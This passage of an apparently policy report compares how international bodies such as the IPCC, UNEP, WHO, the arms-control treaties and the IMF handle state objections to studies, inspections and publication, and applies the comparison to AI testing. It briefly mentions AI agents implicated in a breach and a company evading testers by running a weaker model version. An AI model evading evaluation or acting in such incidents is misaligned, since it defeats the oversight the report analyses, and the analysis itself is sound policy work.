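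Finally, short delays add up. No session deferred the timetable decision by more than about eight months, but the deferrals will total over three years by March 2027. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), Skea said in April 2026 that publishing all the reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. The December session missed that deadline by deferring the question for three more months. If Skea was right, the states that wanted 2029 will get the later date even though the IPCC never agreed to it.

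The deadline may be less strict than it sounds, because a chair has reason to set a firm one to put pressure on delegates. More than 200 authors have pledged to keep writing on schedule. If they do, and the meetings go ahead, governments could still approve the reports in the second half of 2028. But the authors cannot approve the summaries themselves.

The UN Panel's annual report is better protected from delay, because the resolution that created the Panel ties the report to the Global Dialogue, so governments do not negotiate a date each time. But in 2026 the report had only five days to spare, and a one-week delay would have kept the Preliminary Report out of the meeting. A limit on delays that suits the IPCC would be far too long for the Panel.

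Thematic briefs are different because they are not written for a single meeting. After the Hugging Face breach, each company running similar AI agents had to decide how to protect its own systems, and some may have needed to decide that week. For a brief that informs such decisions, the body would do better to estimate the harm from each week's delay, as in the earlier example of an unfixed flaw.

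### Solar geoengineering: two proposals withdrawn

States can also prevent a study by never commissioning it. Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It might reduce warming quickly, but it could also alter rainfall, and one country's use of it could affect the climate of all the others.

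In March 2019 Switzerland and about ten other countries asked the UN Environment Assembly, which governs UNEP, to commission an assessment of geoengineering, including both solar methods and carbon dioxide removal. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed the proposal. One argument was that the IPCC already planned to look at the subject. This was a reasonable concern about duplication, but the IPCC has no mandate to recommend how governments should control the technology. The Assembly customarily decides by consensus, and Switzerland withdrew the draft.

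Switzerland tried again in February 2024 with a narrower proposal for an expert group on solar methods alone. This time much of the resistance came from African governments. With support from some Latin American and Pacific states, they wanted the Assembly to call on countries not to use the technology at all, and they feared an official expert group would make it look respectable. Other governments would not accept a call for non-use, and Switzerland withdrew this draft too. When the Assembly next met, in December 2025, it passed no resolution on solar geoengineering.

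In 2024, the African governments objected because they thought that studying the technology would itself make its use more likely. This differs from the reasons discussed earlier, since they were not hiding a secret or an embarrassing fact and had no finding to dispute. They may have been right, but a study might equally have strengthened their case. In 2023, between the two attempts, UNEP's head convened a small independent group to review the evidence, and it advised against large-scale use under present conditions.

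UNEP did not need a resolution for that review, so the states that blocked the 2019 proposal did not keep UNEP from publishing on the subject. But Switzerland had asked for an intergovernmental assessment, and the review was a short one by a few experts, who themselves called for a fuller assessment. It is hard to say how many governments opposed the proposal, because its sponsors withdrew the draft before a vote.

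### Nuclear war: two studies approved by vote

Studies of nuclear war went ahead despite opposition from much more powerful states because their sponsors were willing to hold a vote. In 2024 Ireland and New Zealand proposed a UN scientific panel on the physical effects and social consequences of nuclear war. The UN had not studied the subject comprehensively since the late 1980s, and climate models have improved greatly since then.

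The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the proposal on 1 November 2024 by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against, the United States abstained, and China voted in favour. The full Assembly adopted the text that December as resolution 79/238. Britain argued that a new panel would add nothing because everyone already knows that a nuclear war would be devastating. That is true, but a government cannot work out from it how far crop yields would fall in a country thousands of kilometres from the fighting.

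The World Health Assembly, where the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) make decisions, held a similar vote in May 2025. It voted 86 to 14, with 28 abstentions, to ask the WHO to update its reports on how nuclear war would affect health and health services. The most recent of these reports dates from 1987. Nuclear-armed states were again among the opponents.

| Proposal | Decision | Result | What became of the study |
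|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering assessment, 2019 | Consensus sought | Sponsor withdrew it | None commissioned |
| Solar geoengineering expert group, 2024 | Consensus sought | Sponsor withdrew it | None commissioned |
| UN panel on nuclear war, 2024 | Vote in committee | 144–3, 30 abstentions | The Secretary-General appointed 21 experts in 2025; report due in 2027 |
| WHO update on nuclear war and health, 2025 | Vote | 86–14, 28 abstentions | Update due in 2029 |

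If consensus had been required, the three states that opposed the UN panel could have stopped it, although they cast only 2% of the votes for or against. Opponents of the WHO study cast 14%. Both shares are well short of the third that could block a decision under a two-thirds rule.

The comparison with geoengineering is not a clean test of voting, though. Only three states opposed the UN panel on nuclear war, whereas much of the Environment Assembly had doubts about the 2024 geoengineering draft. If the Assembly had voted, Switzerland might have lost, or won on a text that other governments had rewritten into a call for non-use.

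Voting also left a better record, because anyone can look up which governments opposed the nuclear war studies and compare their votes with what they said in the debate. The same is true of the vote on the UN Panel's members, which the United States and Paraguay lost.

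## What happens when a study needs the objecting state's cooperation?

A scientific body can vote to commission a study over a state's objection, but it can't obtain evidence that only that state holds unless the state shares it. The state can end that part of the study by refusing the request for evidence or leaving it unanswered.

Scientists writing a climate assessment can often make up for one country's missing data with published research from others. Researchers looking for the origin of COVID-19 could study the virus's genome anywhere, but most of the hospital, market and laboratory records that might show how the first people caught it were in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors first detected the disease.

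### The terms that China and the WHO agreed

In May 2020 the World Health Assembly asked the head of the WHO to identify the animal source of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, and how it reached people. The request gave the WHO no power to enter China, so it had to negotiate. The terms of reference it agreed with China that July (WHO 2020) divided the work into two phases. The first would be short studies in Wuhan of hospital records, deaths, stored blood and the Huanan seafood market, where many early patients had worked or shopped. An international team would then plan longer studies based on the results. China and the WHO had to agree on the team's members.

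The terms set out an approach "not excluding any hypothesis". But the list of first-phase studies included no review of Wuhan's laboratories, and mentioned laboratory workers only as one group whose stored blood might be worth testing. The team could therefore consider a laboratory accident, but the plan gave it little means of testing that hypothesis.

According to the joint report on the origins of SARS-CoV-2 (WHO, 2021), the WHO sent China a list of ten outside experts on 30 September 2020, and China replied two weeks later that it had no objection. Staff from the WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health brought the international team to 17 members, and China also had 17. The international team was in Wuhan from 14 January to 10 February 2021, but spent the first half of the visit in quarantine, talking to their Chinese colleagues by video.

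Chinese researchers carried out the first-phase studies, and the joint report gives the methods and results as they presented them. The visitors could request further analysis and received some, but they depended on their hosts for the underlying records. For example, health institutions in Wuhan reviewed 76,253 records of respiratory illness from October and November 2019 and found 92 patients whose symptoms were compatible with COVID-19. Later tests and reviews ruled out all 92. The team recommended repeating the exercise because reviewers had relied on early definitions of the disease that could miss cases.

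In the joint WHO-China study of the origins of COVID-19, members reached all conclusions jointly and with equal weight. Even a simple majority would have needed at least one Chinese member, so the Chinese side could block any conclusion it opposed as a group. The team rated a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely" and infection through frozen food "possible". The Chinese members didn't necessarily push for those ratings, since all members served in a personal capacity and some of the international members may have agreed with the ratings. But a reader can't tell what the ratings would have been without the Chinese members.

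### China's refusal of the second phase

The WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, criticised the joint report as soon as it came out, saying he expected future studies to include "more timely and comprehensive data sharing" (Fortune, 2021). The United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and other countries complained in a joint statement that the experts had lacked complete, original data and samples.

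In July 2021 Tedros proposed a second phase of the Covid origins probe that included audits of laboratories and research institutions in the area of the first known cases, according to Inquirer News' *China says WHO plan to audit labs in Covid origins probe 'arrogant'* (2021). A week later Zeng Yixin, the deputy head of China's National Health Commission, said it was "impossible" for China to accept the plan. Caixin's *China Rejects WHO Plan to Reinvestigate Covid Lab-Leak Theory* (2021) reports that Zeng was "shocked" that the plan included the laboratory hypothesis.

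China could argue that, under the agreed terms, the second phase should build on the results of the first, in which the joint team had rated a laboratory incident extremely unlikely. The WHO could reply that the same terms excluded no hypothesis. But the terms did not specify who would settle such a disagreement, so China's refusal settled it. Agreeing to the first phase had not committed China to any particular study in the second.

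### What the advisory group never received

The WHO then set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO) in November 2021, with 27 experts to evaluate the available findings and advise on further studies. SAGO could publish without permission from China or any other state, but it could evaluate only what others had published or chose to share.

SAGO met 52 times before publishing WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). It had no access to original raw data from any source. Most of the published evidence supported an animal origin, but the group could not say when, where or how the virus first infected people. WHO had asked China several times for the health records of staff at Wuhan's laboratories and for documents on their safety practices. Without these, SAGO concluded that it could neither rule out nor prove that a laboratory accident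 had started the pandemic.

The gaps also weakened the case for an animal origin. According to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*, Tedros said China had not provided hundreds of viral sequences from early patients or more detailed information on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets. Records of the animal trade might have confirmed a natural origin. If so, China has prolonged suspicion of its laboratories by withholding the records.

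China did supply some evidence. Following a recommendation from the 2021 report, its scientists tested 43,850 stored samples from 32,484 blood donors in Wuhan. They found no antibodies to the virus, which suggests that it was not spreading widely there before December 2019. SAGO and the WHO also asked Germany and the United States for information, including the data behind government reports on the virus's origin, and did not receive everything they requested. Intelligence agencies have sources to protect, but the experts could not check the reports without the underlying data.

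Three SAGO members, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked the WHO not to list them as authors. A fourth made the same request and resigned two weeks before publication. The other 23 signed the report, so the dissenters lost their influence over the text without stopping its publication. CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025) reports that China's National Health Commission rejected part of the report and alleged manipulation by "certain countries and individuals". The commission also said SAGO had drawn no conclusion contrary to the 2021 joint study. This claim is hard to accept because the joint team called a laboratory incident extremely unlikely, while SAGO said it lacked the information to judge.

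### What can outsiders infer from a refusal?

A refusal is weak evidence of guilt if innocent states often refuse too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a state is hiding something. A state with something to hide refuses access 90% of the time, and an innocent state refuses 60% of the time because it dislikes foreign inspectors on principle. After a refusal, the probability that the state is hiding something is

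(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

The refusal barely changes the estimate. If innocent states refused only 5% of the time, the same calculation would give 67%. An assessment body should therefore report a refusal without treating it as an admission of guilt. It also benefits from making access routine, because a refusal is much stronger evidence when other states normally accept. Arms control treaties try to make access routine by having states promise it before anyone knows whose territory inspectors will want to enter.

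### Two ways to vote on an inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member may request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, and every member has agreed in advance to permit one. Under Article IX, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all members of the treaty's 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request, because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope.

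The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has the opposite default. According to CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2022), an inspection would need votes in favour from at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members, and the Council would have 96 hours to decide. Under both treaties, neither the state that requests an inspection nor the state that would be inspected can vote.

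| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| If the Council does not act | Inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Votes that decide it | 31 to stop it | 30 to approve it |
| Smallest group that can stop it | 31 members (76%) | 22 members (43%) |
| Smallest group that can make sure it happens | 11 members (27%) | 30 members (59%) |

Stopping a chemical weapons inspection takes the votes of three quarters of the Council's 41 members, or 31, so 11 members can save an inspection by not voting to stop it. An inspection under the test-ban treaty needs 30 votes in favour, so 22 of that Council's 51 members can stop it by withholding theirs. If both of the states concerned sit on the relevant Council, they have no vote, so nine other members could save a chemical weapons inspection and 20 others could stop a nuclear one.

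Abstentions matter as much as the vote totals, because a government that wants to avoid offending either side will probably abstain. Abstentions help the inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where a suspected state can block an inspection only by persuading 31 governments to call the request baseless within 12 hours. They help the suspected state under the test-ban treaty, where enough abstentions would prevent an inspection.

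The test-ban treaty makes an inspection harder to start than to continue. Inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of approval, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all members, 26 of 51, votes within 72 hours to end it. Drilling for radioactive samples, the most intrusive step, needs 26 votes in favour.

Both treaties also allow penalties for a state that abuses its right to request inspections. Under the test-ban treaty, the Council could make the state pay for the preparations, or suspend that right or its right to serve on the Council.

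Neither voting rule has been tested in practice. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The threat of inspection may have deterred violations, but governments may also have held back because they feared retaliation or did not want to reveal the intelligence behind a request. The test-ban treaty is still not in force, because all 44 states listed in one of its annexes must ratify it first, and some, including the United States and China, have not. Any of the 44 can therefore keep the treaty from taking effect, even though none of them could veto an inspection under it. The treaty texts are good evidence of what governments will agree to in writing, but not of how they would vote in a crisis.

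### Managed access

A state is more likely to admit inspectors if it can hide secrets that have nothing to do with their questions. Managed access is a procedure for this. Under the test-ban treaty, the inspected state may:

- cover sensitive displays, stores and equipment
- limit radiation measurements to whether the relevant kinds of radiation are present
- close off sites of up to 4 square kilometres each, and 50 square kilometres in total

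A state that closes a site to inspectors must make every reasonable effort to answer their questions in another way. If the inspectors show that they need to enter the site to do their work, the state must admit some of them for specific tasks, but it may still cover unrelated equipment.

The inspected state keeps "the final decision" on access, so it could still refuse entry. But the inspectors must describe in their report how much access they received, and any inspector whose observations differed may attach a separate account. The inspected state has 48 hours to comment on the draft and to identify unrelated information that should not circulate. The head of the treaty organisation must adopt the state's proposed changes "wherever possible" and annex its comments to the report, but the state cannot withhold the report.

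Managed access might have narrowed the dispute over Wuhan's laboratories. Auditors could have read staff health records with the names removed, or received only the answer to a specific question, such as whether anyone had been treated for pneumonia in the autumn of 2019. China might still have refused, since Zeng objected to the laboratory hypothesis itself. But privacy and the protection of unrelated research would have been weaker grounds for refusing such a limited request.

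### Which AI studies need permission?

Many AI studies depend on the companies that build the systems, unlike the reviews of published research that the UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report produce.

| Study | Whose cooperation it needs | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Review of published research | Nobody's | None |
| Test of a model that anyone can download | Nobody's, once copies are public | None |
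| Test of a model that the company runs as a service | The company's, to keep an account open | Testers lose access but keep earlier results |
| Test of an unreleased model | The company's, and possibly its government's | No test |
| Inquiry into an incident | That of whoever holds the logs | Gaps, unless someone else has similar records |

Access to a model affects whether outsiders can check an objection as well as whether a study can start. A government that doubts the results of a test on a downloadable model can repeat the test. If the model is unreleased, only people with access can repeat it, and everyone else has to decide whether to believe the testers or the company.

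No treaty gives an international body the right to test an AI company's unreleased models. Even if the UN Panel adopted the Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule, it could not use a vote to gain access to data centres, because states have not agreed to grant it.

### How governments test AI systems together

The closest thing to international inspection of AI is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government testing institutes founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

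The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first joint test, which the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran in the autumn of 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, which its developer, Meta, had released for download, on three public sets of questions. The three institutes met weekly and then discussed preliminary results with the rest of the network. The paper describes no step at which Meta or any government had to approve the findings.

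The American, British and Singaporean institutes' first scores for the same model on a set of school mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points. If each institute had published separately, a government could have picked the result it preferred. But they shared their code and output logs, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and extracted the final answers differently. After they corrected for this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. They could settle the disagreement because all three could run the model.

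Later tests involved more members. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the next one, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the third, which tested AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and ran the main tests, while other members checked the agents' behaviour in their own languages. The United Kingdom led the work on cyberattacks.

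Nine of the ten members took part in each of these two exercises. The United States is not on either list of participants, and there is no sign that it tried to stop either exercise. The network evidently does not need every member to join a test, so a member cannot veto a test by staying out. Members that take part have some influence over the results, because they supply translations, judgements and analysis that the others would struggle to replace.

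Seah and colleagues don't name the agents they tested in the fraud and leaks exercise. "Model A" is a larger model whose files the developer keeps private, and "Model B" is a smaller one that anyone can download. They say the main purpose was to improve testing methods, not to produce test results. Leaving out the names also gives a company or its government little reason to object. But readers can't tell which product failed, so the results are of little use to anyone deciding whether to buy or regulate it. A body that named the systems would provide more useful information and should expect more objections.

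The network does not appear to have published a rule on who must consent to a joint test or approve its publication. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a February 2026 summary of the members' discussions by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists what evaluators should share as an open question. Canada's institute has since argued for as much transparency as possible, with exceptions for details such as test questions on biological weapons, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The lack of rules has probably caused little trouble so far because the tests have not threatened anyone's secrets. Members would find it much harder to agree on a joint test of an unreleased model from one member's leading company.

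Such a test could use a form of managed access in which the company runs the testers' questions on its own computers and keeps the model's files and training data private. The only result the testers would publish is whether the model had crossed a danger threshold, much as nuclear inspectors may learn only whether certain kinds of radiation are present. They would also list the access they had asked for and what they received. Readers could then notice a silent withdrawal, which was possible in METR's review of four companies.

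AI testers would still be in a weaker position than nuclear inspectors. Radioactive traces are hard to fake, but a company could run the test questions on a weaker version of its model unless testers could confirm which version they were using. The test-ban treaty also has a worldwide network of monitoring stations that can detect distant explosions, so a state can request an inspection using evidence gathered outside the suspect's territory. An unreleased model normally leaves no such evidence. The Hugging Face breach was an exception because OpenAI's agents left traces in a second company's systems.

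## How do notice periods, deadlines and presumed consent work?

Notice periods, deadlines and presumed consent give a state time to object without letting it stall a project indefinitely. International procedures combine these rules differently for research at sea, building in Antarctica, disease outbreaks, and International Monetary Fund (IMF) reports on members' economies. A state can refuse outright under the marine and IMF rules, but under the Antarctic and outbreak rules it can only comment and sometimes cause delay.

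### Marine research: four months to answer

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) gives a coastal state more control over foreign scientists the closer they come to its shore. In the territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles out, they need the state's express consent, so its silence counts as refusal. They also need consent in the exclusive economic zone, which extends to 200 nautical miles, and on the continental shelf. But there the state should normally grant it for peaceful research that adds to scientific knowledge, and may not delay or deny it unreasonably. In the waters beyond the zone, scientists do not need permission.

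Presumed consent applies in the economic zone and on the shelf. At least six months before the project starts, the researchers' government must send the coastal state a description of its aims, methods, exact location, dates, sponsors and leaders, and of how the coastal state could take part. Under Article 252, the project may begin six months after the coastal state receives this information, unless the state replies within four months that:

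- it withholds consent
- the description does not match the evident facts
- it needs more information
- the researchers have not met their obligations from an earlier project

If a government sends a full description on 1 January, the coastal state has until 1 May to reply. If it does not reply, the ship can start work on 1 July. The scientists can use the two months in between to hire a crew, knowing that the deadline for objecting has passed.

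The United Nations treaty also limits the reasons for withholding consent. A coastal state may refuse a project that:

- has direct significance for exploring or exploiting natural resources
- involves drilling into the shelf, explosives or harmful substances
- involves building artificial islands or similar structures
- rests on an inaccurate description, or comes from researchers with unmet obligations

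The first ground is the easiest to apply broadly, because a survey of fish or seabed sediment may interest a fishing fleet or a mining company as well as scientists. On the continental shelf beyond 200 miles, the state can use this ground only in areas it has publicly designated for exploitation or detailed exploration.

States can most easily delay the timetable by requesting more information. The convention does not limit how many times a state can ask, so a state could send a question on the last day of the fourth month and another after each answer. For scientists who can work only in one season, that could delay the work by a year. A standard UN application form, which UNESCO's oceanographic commission (IOC) reproduces in its guidance, leaves a state less to ask about.

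In return for consent, the coastal state may also put its own scientists on the ship at no cost, and it receives the results, access to data and samples, and help in interpreting them if it asks. The researchers must normally make their findings available internationally. But for a project with direct significance for natural resources, the coastal state can require its approval for publication as a condition of letting the ship in.

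Under Article 297, a coastal state need not accept a binding ruling on whether it applied the listed grounds correctly when it refused consent. The researching state can ask for conciliation, but the conciliators' report is not binding, and they may not question a decision to withhold consent on the listed grounds. The list therefore limits the reasons a state can give more than the decisions it can make. How well the system works depends on how often states refuse or answer late, which can't be learned from the treaty text.

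Article 247 sets a separate rule for projects run by international organisations. If a coastal state belongs to the organisation and approved the detailed project when the organisation decided to carry it out, the state is treated as having authorised the work in its own waters unless it objects within four months of being notified. It therefore can't block the project by not replying.

### Antarctica: a delay of at most 15 months

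Seven states claim parts of Antarctica, but the 1959 Antarctic Treaty put their claims on hold, so no government can act as the landowner and refuse a project. The *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991) instead gives the other states a right to review a project.

Under *Annex I to the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, the state planning an activity first judges its likely impact through its own national procedures. If the impact is less than "minor or transitory", the activity can go ahead at once. If it is likely to be more than that, as with a new research station, the state must prepare a comprehensive evaluation:

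1. It circulates a draft to all parties and the public, who have 90 days to comment.
2. It sends the draft to the treaty's environmental committee at least 120 days before the next annual meeting of the parties.
3. It waits until the meeting has had an opportunity to consider the draft, but this wait cannot delay its decision beyond 15 months from the date of circulation.
4. It publishes a final evaluation, which must address the comments and include or summarise them, at least 60 days before work starts.

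The 15-month limit gives the other states roughly one chance to discuss the draft. A draft that just missed the 120-day deadline for one meeting would wait about 16 months for the next, so the limit could expire before that meeting. Because the limit runs from the date of circulation, the parties cannot extend it by postponing their discussion from one meeting to the next, as IPCC governments have done with their timetable.

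The parties can criticise a project but cannot veto it. The proposing state makes the final decision after addressing the comments in public. *The Antarctic Regulations 1995* (1995) wrote this duty into British law. A minister who asks for a final evaluation must send the applicant written comments from members of the public and other treaty parties, the committee's advice, and an account of the meeting's discussion. The applicant must take these into account but does not have to accept them.

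The main weakness is that the proposing state decides how serious the impact is, so it can avoid international review by calling its own project minor. A scientific body that could decide which of its studies were sensitive enough to need comments from states would have a similar incentive to classify too few as sensitive.

### Outbreaks: consultation within hours

The WHO has to warn governments about new diseases quickly, so its deadlines are short. WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) are binding and require a state to report an event that may be an international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO also picks up reports from doctors, journalists and laboratories. Before acting on one of these, it has to consult the state concerned and try to verify the report, and the state has 24 hours to send at least an initial reply.

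The WHO must also offer to help the state assess the risk. If the state does not accept, the WHO can share its information with other states when the size of the risk justifies it. It must take that state's views into account but does not need its agreement.

Information that a state reported itself has more protection. The WHO may not normally make it generally available to other states without agreement until at least one of these conditions holds:

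- the WHO's head has declared an international emergency
- the WHO has confirmed that the disease is spreading between countries
- control measures are unlikely to work, or the state lacks the capacity to carry them out
- the movement of travellers or goods calls for immediate international controls

Even then, the WHO has to consult the state before sharing the information. It may also inform the public if other information about the event is already out and people need an authoritative account. This extra protection gives states a reason to report early, because a government that reports an outbreak keeps some control over its own information for a while. The protection doesn't cover a journalist's account if that comes out first.

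If the WHO's head and the state still disagree after 48 hours about whether to declare an emergency, the head consults a committee of experts and then makes the final decision. The state may present its views to the committee but may not ask for the meeting to be postponed for that purpose. An AI risk body could copy this rule almost unchanged, because it lets a state be heard without letting it delay the decision.

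The regulations are less clear about what a state's silence means. WHO's *Reference document* (2023), which compiles the amendments that states proposed before the last revision, includes one that would have treated a state's failure to accept WHO's offer of help within 48 hours as a rejection. WHO would then have been free to share its information. Like presumed consent, the amendment would have treated silence as an answer, but as a refusal that allowed publication rather than as agreement.

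The amendments that states adopted in 2024 left out that deadline but strengthened some duties. For example, a state without enough information to decide whether to notify the WHO of an event "should" now keep it informed, whereas the earlier text used "may". According to the WHO, the amended text has been current since 19 September 2025. The amendments took effect through presumed consent, since they bind every state that did not reject them in time.

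The International Health Regulations would let the WHO share a hospital's report of unexplained pneumonia over a government's objection, but the WHO can't share patient records that the government withholds from it, as the COVID-19 investigation showed.

### IMF reports: presumed publication

IMF staff usually review each member's economy once a year and write a report for the Executive Board, whose directors represent the member countries. Mannathoko explains in *Transparency Policy*, a background study for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, that the IMF's founding treaty normally bars it from publishing its views on a member without that member's consent. The IMF has therefore spent two decades making consent the default.

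The IMF's *2025 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2025) sets out the current rules. If a member says nothing before the Board finishes discussing a report, the IMF presumes consent and publishes promptly. The member can instead object, ask for deletions or request more time. A member that requests more time has 14 days after the Board meeting and can ask to extend this to 28. After that, silence counts as consent, although the IMF first settles any outstanding requests for changes.

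A member can still refuse publication. The IMF then publishes a short statement saying that the Board has discussed the report and that the member has not agreed to its release. The Board can override a refusal only with 70% of the total votes, and only to publish a report on economic conditions that directly tend to cause a serious imbalance in members' international payments.

### Did presumed consent raise publication rates?

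Publication rose steeply as the IMF moved from voluntary to presumed consent. The table's figures come from the IMF for the years up to 2008, the IMF's *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy and Open Archives Policy* (2024) for 2009–22, and *Key Trends in Implementing the Fund's Transparency Policy* (Mandel, Naseem and colleagues, 2026) for 2023. The dates of the rules come from Mannathoko.

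| Period | Rule on consent | Country reports published |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–02 | Voluntary publication from 2001 | 56% |
| 2003–05 | Publication presumed from 2004 | 83% |
| 2006–08 | Publication presumed | 88% |
| 2009–12 | Silence formally counts as consent from 2009 | 92% |
| 2014–22 | Same | About 96% |
| 2023 | Same | 98% |

Most of the rise came before 2009, so the formal rule on silence can't explain it. The presumption introduced in 2004 probably helped, but the 1997–98 Asian financial crisis had already put the IMF under heavy public pressure to be more transparent. Members seeking loans had another reason to consent to publication, because the IMF's Managing Director generally won't recommend a loan without that consent. Members published every stand-alone report on IMF lending that the Board discussed from 2021 to 2023, compared with 94% to 96% of stand-alone reports on members'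 economies.

Presumed consent also worked less well in practice than intended, because IMF staff hesitated to publish when a member had said nothing and asked for explicit consent instead. Before the reform, a member that asked for more time faced no firm deadline. Between 2018 and 2022, about 90% of the reports published more than 28 days after the Board meeting were not held up by requests for changes. In 2023, reports on Türkiye and St Lucia took 212 and 196 days to appear, according to Mandel and colleagues. The Board added the 14-day and 28-day limits in November 2024 to end such delays, so the 2023 figures can't show whether the limits have worked.

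Members can also opt out of presumed consent. The 27 that had done so by March 2026 include Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. If one of them stays silent past the deadline, the IMF doesn't publish the report, but it announces that the member has made no decision.

Few members refuse to publish. Of more than 1,600 country reports since 2014, 65 remained unpublished at the time of the 2024 review, and 11 countries accounted for 41 of them. For about 78% of the unpublished reports, the member had either requested no changes or received every change it requested. These governments apparently objected to the report as a whole or to its publication, so a better procedure for correcting passages would not have persuaded them.

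### What members can remove

A member can ask the IMF to delete a passage on only two main grounds. The first is that the passage could trigger a disruptive market reaction, in which case the information must be unpublished, relevant in the near term, and specific enough to create a clear risk. The second is that the passage would seriously undermine a planned policy by revealing its details too early. Political embarrassment is not a ground for deletion. Members can also request corrections of factual errors, unclear wording and misreported views.

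In 2005 an internal IMF report found that members had obtained substantive changes to more than a third of published reports, according to *IMF Modifies Disclosure Policy to Address Deletions, Delay* (2005). Deletions often removed parts of the IMF's own assessments and advice. The IMF then tightened its rules. From 2014 to 2022, about 12% of published country reports had deletions.

The IMF approved 88% of the 286 deletion requests that members made in 2023, up from 48% the year before. Mandel and colleagues attribute the increase to a new debt framework under which the IMF routinely deletes certain results. Without those deletions, the approval rate still rose from 39% to 75%. Members may have learned to make better requests, or reviewers may have become more lenient, but the figures don't show which. They also leave out some bargaining, because about 30% of the IMF's mission chiefs, who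 lead its work on individual countries, screen out requests that they think fall outside the rules.

The routine deletions solve a problem with redaction that a scientific body could also face. The IMF explained that if a debt-risk result normally appeared in every report, leaving it out of one country's report would be a negative signal to investors. It now removes the same near-term risk results from the published reports on all countries that borrow on financial markets, so investors can't infer anything about a particular country from a missing result.

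The Managing Director must recommend against publishing a report if the requested deletions would undermine its overall assessment and the IMF's credibility. This stops a member from publishing a report weakened by deletions under the IMF's name, but a member that wanted no report published would still get the outcome it wanted.

### Does the right to refuse soften the text?

The IMF's *2026 Guidance Note on the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026) bars staff from negotiating reports with governments or, with some exceptions, showing them drafts. Staff should still discuss every major issue with the government beforehand, so that the report contains no surprises, and check that they have described its views correctly. A government that disagrees can have a statement published with the report.

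Surveys suggest that some pressure gets through. The IMF asked directors, governments and mission chiefs for the 2024 review:

| Group | Replies | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mission chiefs | 109 of 148 | 74% had felt no pressure from governments or directors' offices to water down a report |
| Mission chiefs | 109 of 148 | 47% said the need for good relations with governments could limit candour |
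| Governments | 74 of 190 | 48% said political sensitivities may have made reports less candid |
| Executive directors | 21 of 24 | 37% said a refusal to publish could create pressure to water down reports |

The directors' figure represents only seven or eight people, and fewer than half of governments replied. The mission chiefs' answers are more useful because the chiefs write the reports, although they also have a professional interest in appearing independent. Their answers suggest that direct pressure is uncommon, but that many chiefs consider the relationship with a government as they write. In an earlier staff survey, reported in the IMF's *Review of Institutional Safeguards* (2022), 18% believed someone had unduly influenced their work, which could include their own managers as well as governments. The review also warned that staff who expect pressure may censor themselves, which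 a count of deletions would not reveal.

### The four procedures compared

| | Marine research | Antarctic projects | Disease outbreaks | IMF country reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Plan for research in a state's economic zone or on its shelf | Draft evaluation of a project with more than a minor or transitory impact | Report of a possible international emergency | Board discussion of a report on a member |
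| Deadline | 4 months to answer, after 6 months' notice | 90 days for comments; 15 months' delay at most | 24 hours for a first reply; 48 hours to agree on an emergency | End of the Board meeting, or 14 to 28 days later on request |
| Permitted grounds | Four listed grounds for refusal | Any, but only as comments | Any, but only as views | Any for refusing publication; two main grounds for deletions |
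| Effect of silence | Consent | The project can proceed | No agreement needed, but no fixed point at which silence frees the WHO to share | Consent, unless the member has opted out |
| Who can override an objection | Nobody | The state proposing the project | The WHO's head | The Board, with 70% of votes, in one narrow case |

The deadlines tend to be shorter for subjects that move faster. An outbreak can cross a border in a day, while a research station takes years to plan. A state's power to refuse is strongest where outsiders need something it controls, such as access to its waters. In Antarctica, where no state's ownership is generally accepted, states settled for comments and a limited delay, partly because each wanted to be free to build its own stations.

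### Which rules suit a body that reviews evidence?

The marine consent rule makes sense because scientists have to enter the coastal state's zone. The nearest equivalent in AI is testing an unreleased model or inspecting a data centre, where a government or company controls access. Reviewing published papers is more like research on the high seas, since reviewers need nobody's permission. Rights to send observers, receive samples and approve publication also come from control over access, so a state has little claim to them when a body only reviews public evidence.

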